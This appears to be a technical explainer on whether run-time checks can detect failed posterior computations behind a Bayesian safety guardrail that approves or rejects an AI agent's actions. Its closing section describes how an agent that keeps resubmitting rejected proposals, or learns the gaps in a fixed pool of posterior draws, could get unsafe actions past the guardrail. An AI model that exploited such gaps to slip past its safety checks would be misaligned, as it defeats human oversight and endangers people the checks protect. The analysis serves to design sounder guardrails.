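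A clearer advantage of the threshold is that it controls coverage. The study retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Under Chow's rule, these rewards would mean answering when the chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively, which would normally change coverage a great deal, but in eight of the nine settings coverage changed by less than five percentage points. An operator could not reliably make the model more cautious by changing the reward, whereas changing the threshold takes effect immediately.

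The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their error rates after abstention were mostly above 5%, so the results provide little evidence about harm rates of one in 1,000. Accuracy training often made the models' own confidence signals less informative, and the classifier kept working because the researchers refitted it to each trained model. After a model update, a run-time check may therefore need a new confidence score and new calibration cases, even if its threshold worked before.

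## Which run-time checks reveal a failed posterior computation?

When harms are too rare to count, a designer has to rely on the posterior, and at run time the main evidence about its quality comes from the computation that produced it. A Markov chain produces thousands of draws, and importance sampling produces thousands of weights. Most run-time checks test for a pattern that these draws or weights should show if the computation went well. A failed check is good evidence of a problem, but a pass shows only that the check did not detect one particular kind of problem.

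A safety decision depends on the harm estimate, which is the posterior average of h(θ), the chance of harm if hypothesis θ is true. A check that gives no information about this average is of little use for that decision.

### Markov chains

The standard check runs several chains from different starting points and compares them. If all of them have reached the posterior, they cover the same hypotheses, and the pooled draws are no more spread out than the draws of a single chain. The statistic R-hat measures this:

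R-hat = √((N − 1)/N + V/W)

Here N is the number of draws per chain, W is the average variance within a chain, and V is the variance of the chains' means. R-hat approaches 1 as the chains converge on the same distribution. Current software first splits each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so a single drifting chain also raises R-hat.

Suppose one of four 1,000-draw chains is centred a full standard deviation away from the other three. After splitting, R-hat is about 1.10, so this serious disagreement would be borderline under the traditional limit of 1.1. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) recommend at least four chains and a limit of 1.01, which in this example corresponds to a shift of about a third of a standard deviation. They chose the stricter limit partly because R-hat can fall below 1.1 well before the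 chains converge.

They also show that the older version of R-hat misses some failures. In one simulation, they gave one of four chains only a third of the variance of the others, as if it had failed to reach the tails. In another, they used a distribution with infinite variance and shifted one chain by two units. The old R-hat stayed well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions of each simulation.

The rank-normalized version of R-hat makes two changes. First, it ranks each draw among all the draws and replaces it with the value that an equally ranked draw from a normal distribution would have, so extreme values can't dominate the comparison. Second, it repeats the calculation on each draw's distance from the median, which reveals chains with the same centre but different spreads. The reported R-hat is the larger of the two results.

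Agreement between chains is not enough, because successive draws in a chain resemble each other and so carry less information than independent draws. The effective sample size (ESS) is roughly the number of independent draws that would give an equally precise average:

ESS = S / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

S is the total number of draws, and ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart. If the correlation is 0.9 at one step, 0.81 at two steps and so on, the denominator is 19, and 4,000 draws are equivalent to only about 210 independent ones.

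Vehtari and colleagues recommend an effective sample size (ESS) of at least 400, or 50 for each of the eight half-chains. R-hat also needs about this much, because at 50 per half-chain, random scatter in the half-chain means is enough to push R-hat to about 1.01 even when the chains have converged.

The ESS also leads to the Monte Carlo standard error, which estimates how far the computed average is likely to be from the true posterior average because of the limited number of draws:

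standard error = (standard deviation of h over the draws) / √ESS

This has no universal limit, since an acceptable error depends on the decision.

The usual limits suit estimates of the middle of a distribution. Suppose the action is certain to cause harm under hypotheses with a total posterior probability of 0.001. A run with an ESS of 400 has, on average, the equivalent of 0.4 draws from those hypotheses. The standard error of the estimated harm probability is about 0.0016, which is larger than the probability itself. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the harm probability takes an ESS of about 100,000.

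Because convergence can be worse in the tails, Vehtari and colleagues propose a "tail-ESS", the smaller of the effective sample sizes at the 5% and 95% quantiles. But harm that comes from one hypothesis in 1,000 may lie far beyond those quantiles. It is better to compute R-hat and ESS directly on h, which their method allows.

Both statistics are undefined if harm is all or nothing and no draw is harmful, because h is then zero in every draw, its variance is zero, and each statistic becomes zero divided by zero. A rejection rule has to specify what happens in this case, because a program that treats a missing value as "no warning" would allow the action when the draws provide the least information about the harm.

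A sensible rule also checks other parameters and the logarithm of the posterior density, as well as h. *Posterior Analysis*, part of the manual for the widely used Bayesian inference program Stan, explains that convergence is a property of the whole chain. Chains may agree on one quantity while being in different parts of the hypothesis space.

Stan's default algorithm, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, provides a further check. It treats the current hypothesis as a particle rolling over a landscape whose low points are the probable hypotheses, and simulates the particle's path in small steps. The exact path would conserve energy, but where the landscape curves too sharply for the step size, the simulated energy changes substantially and Stan records a divergent transition.

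Divergences matter because they tend to occur near narrow regions that the sampler can't enter, so the draws under-represent those regions. According to Stan's *How to Diagnose and Resolve Convergence Problems*, even a few divergences can't safely be ignored if the user needs completely reliable results, although a few with no pattern are sometimes harmless. A safety rule would naturally set the limit at zero. But the check needs a smooth posterior density, so it isn't available for a sampler that moves among yes-or-no hypotheses.

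Stan also warns when a statistic called E-BFMI falls below 0.3, which suggests that the chains may not have explored heavy tails well. Its "maximum treedepth" warning, which means that the program stopped some simulated paths early to save time, mostly concerns speed. According to Stan's guidance, users can probably ignore it if everything else is fine. A rejection rule that treated every warning alike would send sound posteriors to the fallback just because their computation was slow.

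### Importance sampling

If the proposal, the convenient distribution used in importance sampling, were exactly the posterior, all the weights would be equal. Uneven weights are therefore direct evidence of a mismatch. Measuring the unevenness doesn't require knowing the posterior's normalizing constant, which cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one.

With weights w₁, w₂ and so on scaled in this way, the effective sample size is

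ESS = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

It equals the number of draws if the weights are equal, and 1 if a single draw has all the weight.

A simple example shows how quickly the ESS can collapse. Let the posterior be a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, N(0, I), and let the proposal have the same centre but a standard deviation of s in every direction, N(0, s²I). In one dimension, the average squared weight, relative to the square of the average weight, is s²/√(2s² − 1). The dimensions are independent, so these factors multiply, and for a large sample the effective fraction of the draws is

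(√(2s² − 1) / s²)^d

With s = 1.2, the proposal is only 20% too wide. In one dimension, 95% of the sample survives.

| Dimensions | Effective fraction | ESS from 4,000 draws | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3,809 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 61% | 2,450 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 30 | 19 |
| 300 | 0.00004% | below 1 | 7,100 |

A 5% loss in each of 100 directions leaves almost nothing, even though the proposal looks fine in any one of them. Its tails are heavier than the posterior's, as textbooks often recommend, and the weights have a finite upper limit. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, found the same collapse with a different heavy-tailed proposal. By 128 dimensions, only a few of their 10,000 draws had weights noticeably above zero.

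The last column of the table uses a theorem from Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), *The sample size required in importance sampling*. It shows that, in a fairly general setting, the required number of draws is about exp(KL). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the posterior, which is the posterior average of the log ratio of the posterior density to the proposal density. In the example it is 0.0295 per dimension, so the required number of draws grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The theorem's estimate has a margin of error that depends on how much the log ratio varies. In 100 dimensions, this margin is roughly a factor of nine either way.

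Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a version of their result for rare events, which is more relevant to harm. If the probability of harm is 0.001, an estimate of 0 is off by only 0.001 but is useless, so the relative error should be small. This takes about exp(KL_A) draws, where KL_A compares the proposal with the posterior restricted to the harmful hypotheses. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the bound. With exp(KL_A + t) draws, the average relative error is at most e^(−t/4) plus a term for the variation in the log ratio. Reducing the first term to 10% takes t = 9.2, or about 10,000 times exp(KL_A) draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis say their bounds may not be tight, so the number needed in practice may be much lower.

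Even a perfect posterior sampler is subject to this requirement. If the proposal is the posterior itself and the harmful hypotheses have a total probability of 0.001, exp(KL_A) is 1/0.001, or 1,000. If the proposal instead picks harmful hypotheses half the time, and samples them in proportion to their posterior probabilities, exp(KL_A) falls to 2. This is a large reduction, but it requires knowing in advance which hypotheses are harmful, and that changes with each action. The sampler must also still cover the harmless hypotheses, because it divides by a total that includes their weights.

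KL can't be computed in practice because it depends on the unknown posterior. A common substitute is to estimate the variance of the result from the weights and stop sampling once it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this is unsound. For any tolerance, the variance check will probably pass by a certain sample size, which is the same for every problem. Some problems need more draws than that, so the check will probably pass too early on them. They call the proof conceptual because this sample size is impractically large, around 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1. The theorem also doesn't cover the scaled weights that most people use.

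The weakness also matters in practice. In the 300-dimensional row, the formula gives an ESS far below 1, but the ESS computed from an actual run can never be less than 1. The computed ESS is too high because the enormous weights that would lower it are so rare that the run has not drawn any yet.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking instead whether the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated runs, is below a limit such as 0.01. In one illustration they used 500 repetitions for each sample size, and few systems could run that many before every action. They also give a counterexample in which half of the posterior's probability is on a single hypothesis that the proposal almost never draws.

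The Pareto k-hat diagnostic of Vehtari and colleagues needs only one run. It fits a curve to the largest weights, 189 of them for a run of 4,000 draws, to estimate k, which measures how slowly the weights thin out towards the top. When k is above 0.5, the weights behave as if their variance were infinite, and when it is above 1, as if their average were infinite too. The pattern among the large weights that did appear can therefore indicate that larger ones have yet to appear.

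They derive a rule of thumb for the number of draws needed for a reliable estimate:

S ≥ 10^(1/(1 − k))

| k | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 2,200 |
| 0.8 | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 billion |

The limit for k-hat is therefore 1 − 1/log₁₀(S) in small samples, where S is the number of draws, and 0.7 in larger ones. The formula gives 0.5 for 100 draws and 0.67 for 1,000. The limit never exceeds 0.7 because above that value the estimate's bias, which the standard error doesn't include, starts to dominate. The method also replaces the largest weights with smoother values from the fitted curve, which makes the estimate more stable.

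The k-hat statistic also works for any average, including one from a Markov chain. Stan's guide to Pareto diagnostics simulates four chains for quantities with increasingly heavy tails. R-hat is 1.0 and the rank-based ESS is 2,284 for all of them, since the ranks are identical. But one quantity has no finite mean, so its computed average is meaningless. Only k-hat reveals this, with a value of 1.0. Harm probabilities can't have an infinite mean because they lie between 0 and 1, but a system that estimates expected damage in dollars could have this problem.

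### Variational and neural approximations

A variational approximation comes with no chains to compare and no weights. The optimiser reports a score, but the score includes an unknown constant, so no particular value means that the approximation is good (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018, *Yes, but Did It Work?*).

Yao and colleagues treat the approximation as an importance sampling proposal. They draw a few thousand hypotheses from it, compute prior times likelihood divided by the approximation's density for each, and estimate k-hat from the largest ratios. If k-hat is below 0.7, the approximation is close enough to use, preferably after correcting it with the ratios as weights. Otherwise, they advise improving the approximation or switching to MCMC. They took the 0.7 limit from an earlier empirical study, whereas Stan's current documentation uses a limit that depends on sample size.

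The k-hat check applies to the case at hand, as a run-time rule must. It also works for a neural posterior if the user can calculate both the likelihood and the network's density at its own draws. Many users of amortised inference have only a simulator, which generates data but doesn't calculate the probability of a given dataset, so they can't use k-hat directly.

Variational approximations tend to be too narrow because the usual objective only weakly penalizes tails that are too light. For a safety decision, this is a more dangerous error than being too wide, because it removes probability from unusual hypotheses. k-hat detects excess narrowness, but perhaps not reliably enough. In one dimension, if the posterior is a standard normal and the approximation is a normal with the same mean and a standard deviation s below 1, k is 1 − s². An approximation that is 40% too narrow therefore has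 k = 0.64 and passes the check.

Suppose the action is harmful if the unknown is more than three standard deviations above its mean. The true harm probability is 0.00135, above the valve's threshold of 0.001. Under the narrow approximation, it is about 0.0000003, too low by a factor of nearly 5,000. Weighting the draws doesn't help, because 4,000 draws from the approximation will almost certainly include none in the harmful region, so the corrected estimate is zero.

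A proposal that is 20% too wide would put about 25 of the 4,000 draws there, enough for a rough estimate. But the earlier table shows the drawback of that extra width in 100 dimensions. Vehtari and colleagues also compute a version of k-hat for the product of weight and h, which can reveal problems specific to the harm estimate, but again only if some draws are harmful.

k-hat can also be too strict. Yao and colleagues point out that it judges the whole joint distribution, and an approximation that is poor overall may still give good estimates of particular quantities. In a model with hundreds of parameters, of which only three affect the valve, errors in the others could cause a false rejection. Computing k-hat for the three parameters alone isn't a way out. Their true joint density is usually unknown, and the paper has an example in which single parameters had very small k values but large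 errors.

### Simulation-based calibration

Other checks test the inference method on simulated problems whose answers are known. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes the usual procedure, which is to draw a hypothesis from the prior, simulate data from it, run the inference method on the data, and record where the true value ranks among the posterior draws. Over many repetitions, an exact method produces every rank about equally often. Too many ranks at the extremes mean the posteriors are too narrow, and a lopsided pattern means they are biased.

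The procedure works for any method that produces posterior draws. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) mentions published uses with variational inference and neural posteriors as well as MCMC. The procedure needs no likelihood and no real outcomes, so it suits amortised networks, and a designer can run it before deployment on as many simulated cases as resources allow.

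Its weakness is that it tests average behaviour. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that even exact Bayesian inference is calibrated only on average over the prior, not for each parameter value. Yao and colleagues write that a method that works on average may still fail on a particular data set.

In an extreme case, a faulty valve program ignores the sensor and always reports a 10% probability of wear. Over many simulated valves, 10% are worn, so the ranks look perfect. Yet after a dip in pressure the correct probability is 31%, and the program's harm estimate is 0.005 when it should be 0.0155. Comparing ranks of a quantity that also depends on the data, such as the likelihood, can expose this fault. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* argues that the choice of such quantities determines which errors the check can detect.

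Rare failures are harder to find. Suppose the method fails on one data set in 200, and a designer runs 1,000 simulations and sorts the ranks into 20 equal bins. Each bin should have about 50 ranks, give or take seven. Even if all five expected failures land in the same bin, the excess is within chance variation. If such failures also pass the run-time checks, they add 0.005 to the bound on total harm, five times the valve's threshold.

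In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) adapt simulation-based calibration to a single query. They draw hypotheses from the posterior for the observed data rather than from the prior. For each hypothesis, they simulate further data, rerun the inference on the observed and simulated data together, and check the ranks as before. This tests the inference method in the region that matters for the current decision. One of their three case studies is a neuroscience model with an amortised neural posterior.

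For a run-time rule, this is a better question than whether the method works on average. But the check simulates data from the posterior under suspicion, so if that posterior leaves out worn valves altogether, none of the simulated data will come from worn valves either.

### What fits between a proposal and an action

The arithmetic of these checks is trivial for a computer. What takes time is producing the numbers that they use.

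| Check | Usual limit | Extra work before each action |
|---|---|---|
| R-hat | Below 1.01 | At least four chains |
| ESS from Markov chains | At least 400 | Almost none after the chains have run |
| Divergent transitions | None | None, since the sampler records them |
| k-hat for importance sampling | Below 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), and at most 0.7 | Almost none |
| k-hat for an approximation | The same | A few thousand likelihood calculations |
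| Simulation-based calibration | Uniform ranks | None, as it runs before deployment |
| Posterior SBC | Uniform ranks | Typically hundreds of further inference runs |

Suppose calculating prior times likelihood takes a millisecond. A k-hat check with 4,000 draws then takes four seconds on one processor, but the calculations don't depend on each other, so 1,000 processors could finish in a few milliseconds. A Markov chain gains much less from extra processors, because each step starts where the previous one ended. If a chain requires 2,000 draws, including the early ones discarded as warm-up, and each draw takes ten calculations, the run takes 20 seconds however many processors are available.

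At that speed, posterior SBC with 500 repetitions would take nearly three hours with MCMC if the repetitions ran one after another. With an amortised network that answers in a millisecond, it would take about half a second. This makes it one of the few thorough checks that a fast neural guardrail could run on every decision, provided the network accepts the combined data.

Checking Markov chains is practical for a chemical plant that makes a few decisions an hour. A car that has to react within a tenth of a second needs an approximation prepared in advance, and can check it with k-hat only if the likelihood is quick to calculate. Stan already automates the Markov chain checks with its `diagnose` command, which goes through divergences, E-BFMI, ESS and R-hat in one pass and reports whether it found any problems.

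### Adding a margin to the threshold

Most of these checks end in a yes or no, but the standard error is a number on the same scale as the harm estimate, so a rule can use it directly. If q is the estimate, SE its standard error and z a chosen multiple, the system rejects the action when

q + z · SE > C

Suppose a sound run on a recently serviced valve puts the probability of wear at 1%. The harm estimate is 0.0006, which is below the threshold of 0.001. The standard deviation of h over the draws is about 0.005, so with an ESS of 400 the standard error is 0.00025. With z = 2, the adjusted estimate is 0.0011, which is above the threshold, so the system refuses. With an ESS of 1,000, the adjusted estimate falls to 0.0009 and the valve can open.

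The first refusal was unrelated to the valve, and a longer run removed its cause. A rule can therefore distinguish two kinds of refusal. If q − z · SE is above C, the risk is almost certainly too high and more computation would be wasted. If C lies between q − z · SE and q + z · SE, the system can keep computing until the question is settled or time runs out, and only then hand over to the fallback.

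The formula assumes normally distributed error, which is a poor assumption when only a few draws are harmful. Suppose harm is all or nothing, and five of 10,000 independent draws are harmful. The estimate is 0.0005 and the standard error is 0.00022. For one-sided 95% confidence, z is 1.645, so the adjusted estimate is 0.00087, which passes. If no draws are harmful, the standard error is zero and any action passes, even if there were only ten draws.

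Vehtari and colleagues (2019) use a beta distribution for the error in a probability, and one can use it here too. With an estimated harm probability q, it is

Beta(ESS · q + 1, ESS · (1 − q) + 1)

With five harmful draws in 10,000, the 95% point is 0.00105, which is above 0.001, so the action fails. With no harmful draws in 400, it is 0.0074, and lowering it to 0.001 takes about 3,000 draws, all harmless. When none of n draws is harmful, the 95% point is about 3/n, as in the certification of rare harms, but posterior draws are much quicker to collect than real cases.

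The margin allows only for the randomness of an otherwise sound run, whichever formula the rule uses. In the faulty valve calculation, the program put the probability of wear at 1% when it should have been 31%. With an ESS of 400, the correct harm probability of 0.0155 is about 60 standard errors above the estimate, so no reasonable z would have covered the gap. The rule therefore has to check R-hat, divergences or k-hat first and should apply the margin only to runs that pass. The order matters even more in importance sampling, because the standard error is itself calculated from the weights.

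The choice of z also depends on how many chances there are to pass the check. An action whose true harm probability is exactly C passes about 2.3% of the time with z = 2. If an agent proposes 100 such actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 90%. A system that checks repeatedly during a long run and stops as soon as the estimate is low enough has a similar problem. Raising z to 4 lowers the 90% to 0.3%, but it also quadruples the ESS needed to approve a safe action. For the recently serviced valve, the required ESS rises from about 600 to about 2,500.

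## How can a wrong posterior pass every check?

Most diagnostics use only the draws the sampler produced, so R-hat, the effective sample size (ESS) and k-hat describe only the regions of the hypothesis space that it visited. If the harmful hypotheses are in a region it never visited, inference can fail without warning.

### A region that the sampler almost never reaches

Suppose 1% of the posterior lies in a region where the action is certain to cause harm, and the action is harmless everywhere else. The true harm probability is 0.01, ten times the valve's threshold of 0.001. The system takes 10,000 importance sampling draws. Its proposal has the right shape both inside and outside the region, but puts only 0.00001 of its probability inside. The chance that no draw lands in the region is

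(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

| Draws in the harmful region | Share of runs | Harm estimate | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 0 | 10,000 |
| One | 9.0% | 9.2% | 118 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 17% or more | About 70 or less |

In nine runs out of ten, all the weights are equal, so the ESS is perfect and there are no large weights for k-hat to detect. Adding a margin doesn't help, because with no harmful draws in 10,000, the 95% point of the beta distribution is 0.0003, which is still below the threshold. The harm estimate is close to the truth when averaged over many runs, but a system that decides from one run will usually get an estimate of zero. *Annealed Importance Sampling* warns that the weights in a sample can vary little even when the estimates are wildly inaccurate.

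A pass is therefore very weak evidence that the run hasn't missed a region like this. If one decision in 100 involves such a region, and 99% of sound runs pass, a passing run still has a 0.9% chance of having missed one.

A 95% chance of reaching the region at least once requires about 300,000 draws. The exp(KL) formula for the whole posterior gives only about 1.06 here, because the proposal is nearly perfect on average. The version for rare events gives 100,000, but using it requires knowing where the harmful region is.

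The missing part can also be most of the posterior. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that when a run has far fewer than exp(KL) draws, there is a set of hypotheses to which it will probably assign a probability of exactly one, whatever the set's true probability. This happens more than 99% of the time if the run is too short by a factor of 22,000. The set's true probability is close to zero when the log weights vary little.

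### When all the chains agree

Markov chains can fail in the same way. Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, ran four chains on a target made of two well-separated, equally probable bell curves. All four started in the same curve and stayed there for 20,000 steps, missing half the distribution. Over 30 repetitions, the highest R-hat was 1.0023 and the lowest ESS was 4,858, both well within the usual limits.

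The paper explains this by splitting the chains' average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = squared error of the chains' average + disagreement between chains

R-hat measures only how much the chains disagree, so it can't detect an error they all share. Scattered starting points help only if at least one chain starts close enough to the missing region to reach it. If each chain has a 1% chance of ending up there, four chains will all miss it 96% of the time, and you would need about 300 chains for a 95% chance of finding it.

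When one chain does find the region, R-hat rises and the system refuses, as it should. But *The MCMC convergence graph* (2026) points out that a large R-hat doesn't show why the chains disagree. They may have settled in different regions, a few may be isolated, or all of them may be mixing poorly. Automatically discarding the odd chain out and rechecking the rest would be dangerous, because that chain may be the only one that found the harmful hypotheses.

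Matsui Smola proves that no finite list of checks can guarantee that a chain has converged, even if every check is exact. Each check compares the average of some function under the chain with its average under the target. The difference between the two distributions is a vector in an infinite-dimensional space, and each check measures its component in one direction. A finite list leaves some directions unmeasured, and the difference can lie entirely in those. For any such list, the paper constructs a chain that has the correct long-run distribution and passes every check at every finite time without having converged.

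This result describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular chain has failed. Extra checks do limit how much error can go undetected. Under assumptions about the smoothness of the error, the largest error that the best m checks can miss shrinks as a power of m. Late in a run, the best functions to check are close to those whose averages the chain corrects most slowly. Users can estimate these functions from pilot runs, but two pilot runs can agree even when both have missed the same region.

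*A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) discusses comparing distributions by the gradients of their log densities. This avoids the unknown normalizing constant, but it can't detect errors in the relative probabilities of disconnected regions. Changing those probabilities shifts the log density by a constant within each region and leaves every gradient the same. An approximation could therefore give the harmful region a probability of 0.001% instead of 1% and still match the true posterior's gradients perfectly.

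### How hard is it to tell whether a chain has converged?

All these checks use a limited set of averages. A program might instead analyse the chain's transition rule, but Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) show in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* that this is also hard in general.

Error here means total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, so it limits the error in a harm probability. The diagnostic receives the chain's transition rule as a circuit, along with a correct upper bound t_max on its mixing time, the number of steps it needs to get within 1/4 of its long-run distribution from any start. The diagnostic only has to distinguish a chain that is fairly close to that distribution by step t (within 0.15, for example) from one that is still far away (more than 0.35, for example)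 at step t or some multiple of it.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is the chain close when it starts from a given state? | SZK-hard |
| Is it close from every starting state? | coNP-hard |
| Is it close from every starting state, with no limit on the mixing time? | PSPACE-complete |

SZK, coNP and PSPACE are classes of problems. A fast method for a problem that is hard for one of these classes would give a fast method for every problem in the class, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. In the first two rows, "fast" means that the running time grows only polynomially with t, t_max and the size of the circuit.

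The coNP proof resembles the missed-region example. The states are all the ways to set n variables to true or false, and the chain changes one variable at a time. It lingers at any setting that satisfies a given logical formula. The chain mixes in roughly n log n steps if no setting satisfies the formula, but if even one does, a chain that starts there stays much longer than that. A fast diagnostic could therefore determine whether any setting satisfies the formula, a famously hard problem.

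These results rest on unproven but widely accepted conjectures. They concern the hardest chains, so they don't imply that the chains people use in practice are hard to judge. They also apply only when t is well below t_max. In the example with distances of 0.15 and 0.35, the proof for a given starting state covers only runs shorter than about 9% of t_max.

A system that can run for longer than t_max doesn't need a diagnostic. Every additional t_max steps reduce the distance at least fourfold, so it is below 0.001 after 5 × t_max steps. Bhatnagar and colleagues mention several problems where chains provably mix quickly, including integrating log-concave functions, which have a single peak and so no separate region to miss. However, they say that the proven bounds are often too loose to be practical, and that most applications have no useful bound.

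### Methods that provide a bound

Some methods go further than a warning and put a limit on the error, under conditions.

*Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) uses annealed importance sampling, which moves draws from the prior to the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions. Each pass estimates the normalizing constant, and the logarithm of this estimate is too low on average. Running the same procedure backwards from an exact posterior draw gives a logarithm that is too high on average. The average gap between the two logarithms is at least as large as the Jeffreys divergence (the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions) between the sampler's output and the posterior.

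We usually can't draw exactly from a posterior, but simulated data give us one exact draw without any inference. If we draw a hypothesis from the prior and simulate data from it, that hypothesis is an exact draw from the posterior given those data.

The bound works well for large errors. In a test with four regions separated by a barrier, the true divergence was 1.09 and the bound was 1.18. The bound was much looser on an easy problem, where the true divergence was 0.005 and the bound was 0.07. A sampler that puts 0.00001 of its draws in a region where the posterior puts 0.01 of its probability also has a divergence of about 0.07. A bound of that size can't distinguish a good sampler from one that misses a 1% chance of disaster.

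For real data, Grosse and colleagues fit the model's general settings to the data, simulate new data from those settings, and check that the sampler behaves similarly on both. They call this step heuristic and know of no rigorous alternative. The check also relies on an approximate fit to the real data, and that fit may have missed a region of the posterior.

**Coupled chains.** Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*, run pairs of chains, one of which is L steps ahead of the other. The random numbers that drive the two chains are linked so that the chains eventually meet, and from then on they follow the same path. If τ is the step at which the leading chain meets the lagging one, the distance from the target after t steps is at most the average of

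max(0, ⌈(τ − L − t)/L⌉)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With a lag of 1,000 and a run of 5,000 steps, a pair that meets at step 7,500 contributes 2, and one that meets by step 6,000 contributes 0. According to *Double Happiness* (2020), the bound holds under mild conditions and falls much faster with a longer run than with a longer lag.

The true average is a valid bound, but users have to estimate it from simulated meeting times, as *A Gibbs sampler for a class of random convex polytopes* (2019) explains. Suppose one pair in 100,000 separates because a chain enters the harmful region, and then takes 100 million steps to meet. Such pairs alone add about 1 to the average, which correctly makes the bound too large to be useful. But 1,000 simulated pairs will include no such pair 99% of the time, and the estimated bound may then be zero.

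Perfect sampling algorithms produce exact posterior draws. The best known is coupling from the past, which James Propp and David Wilson introduced in 1996. In principle, it starts a chain from every possible state at some time in the past and updates all the chains with the same random numbers. If they have all merged by the present, the current state is an exact draw. If not, the algorithm starts further back and reuses the same random numbers for the steps already simulated.

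Following every state is feasible only for chains with special structure, such as an ordering that lets the program track just the highest and lowest states. The time to merge is also random, and discarding slow attempts can bias the results. When the method works, the usual statistics become trustworthy, including the 3/n limit for a run with no harmful draws.

*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) presents GuBPI, a tool that bounds the posterior without sampling. It works on models written as programs that make random choices. GuBPI divides the possible values of each random choice into intervals and calculates the smallest and largest weight that each combination of intervals could have. The intervals cover every possible value, so no region is left out.

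Suppose the total weight of the harmful hypotheses is between 0.008 and 0.012, and that of the harmless ones is between 0.95 and 1.03. The harm probability is then between 0.008/(0.008 + 1.03), or 0.0077, and 0.012/(0.012 + 0.95), or 0.0125. The system can safely reject the action without knowing the exact value. If it accepts only actions whose upper bound is below the threshold, loose bounds cause false rejections but not silent failures.

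In one test, two standard samplers gave clearly different answers about where a lost pedestrian had started walking. GuBPI took 84 minutes to produce bounds that ruled out one of the answers. Simulation-based calibration on the sampler that gave that answer ran for 32 hours and was inconclusive. On a model with two peaks, of which Markov chains usually find only one, GuBPI took 39 seconds and calibration took an hour. With two unknowns instead of one, GuBPI took four hours and calibration an hour and a half. The computation GuBPI needs grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, since dividing each of ten unknowns into ten intervals gives 10 billion combinations.

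Later methods extend this approach to other kinds of program:

- *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving* (2023) uses polynomials to avoid examining every path through the program, but its cost grows rapidly with the degree of the polynomials.
- Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, follow each loop for a fixed number of rounds and bound the probability that remains. Their simpler method always gives a result, but the programs can't use continuous distributions or negative numbers.
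- Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming*, bound the posterior probability of events over time, such as a system never entering an unsafe state.

The last of these is closest to what a safety specification needs, but it is far from practical. Wang and colleagues tested five small programs, and analyzing each property took between 17 minutes and eight hours. For one posterior probability, estimated at 0.40 by simulation, the bounds were 0.26 and 0.71.

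Guaranteed bounds also depend on the software that computes them. For one property, Wang and colleagues' tool gave a lower bound of 0.5077, which is higher than the simulated probability of 0.5. They attribute such discrepancies to rounding in the numerical solver and consider them harmless borderline cases, but an error of 0.0077 is nearly eight times the valve's threshold. Beutner and colleagues likewise found benchmarks on which an earlier tool's bounds contradicted GuBPI's, and a simulation with a million samples supported GuBPI's.

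### When rejected proposals come back

A low rate of silent failure may not stay low if an agent can keep trying. Suppose each unsafe proposal has a 0.1% chance of passing, and the agent replaces every rejected proposal with a new one. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 unsafe proposals passes is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

In the toy problem of Bengio and colleagues, the agent has ten possible actions. The guardrail removes any it rejects, and the episode ends if none are left, so at most ten proposals can fail. An agent that writes plans or code can produce new variants indefinitely.

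The risk of accepting an unsafe action depends on what fraction of the agent's proposals are safe. Suppose safe proposals pass 90% of the time, unsafe ones pass 0.1% of the time, and the agent keeps proposing actions until one passes. If half of its proposals are unsafe, only about one accepted action in 900 is unsafe. If 999 out of 1,000 are unsafe, more than half of the accepted actions are. That could happen if a task has almost no safe solution, or if the agent's goal conflicts with the safety specification.

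Limiting the agent to three attempts per decision keeps the chance of accepting an unsafe proposal to at most 0.3%, whether or not the errors are independent. The limit rarely blocks a safe agent. If the rejections are independent, an agent whose proposals are all safe would fail three times in a row only once in 1,000 decisions. But retries also have to be limited across decisions. If an agent makes three unsafe proposals in each of 1,000 decisions, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 3,000 will pass.

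Starting a fresh run each time the agent resubmits an action also makes a wrong pass more likely. In the missed-region example, the first run correctly rejects the action about 10% of the time. If the agent then resubmits it, a fresh run will probably pass it, and the chance that the action passes at least once in two attempts is 99%. If the system instead adds the new draws to the old ones, the harmful draw stays in the sample. The posterior over hypotheses doesn't depend on the proposed action, so the system can keep pooling draws across proposals as long as the data stay the same. After 100 runs, the pool contains a million draws and the chance of having missed the region is about 0.005%.

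However, an agent that gets many verdicts from one fixed pool of draws may learn to find actions that are harmful only under hypotheses missing from that pool. One remedy is to recheck each action that passes, using new draws on which the agent has had no feedback, and to reject the action if it fails.

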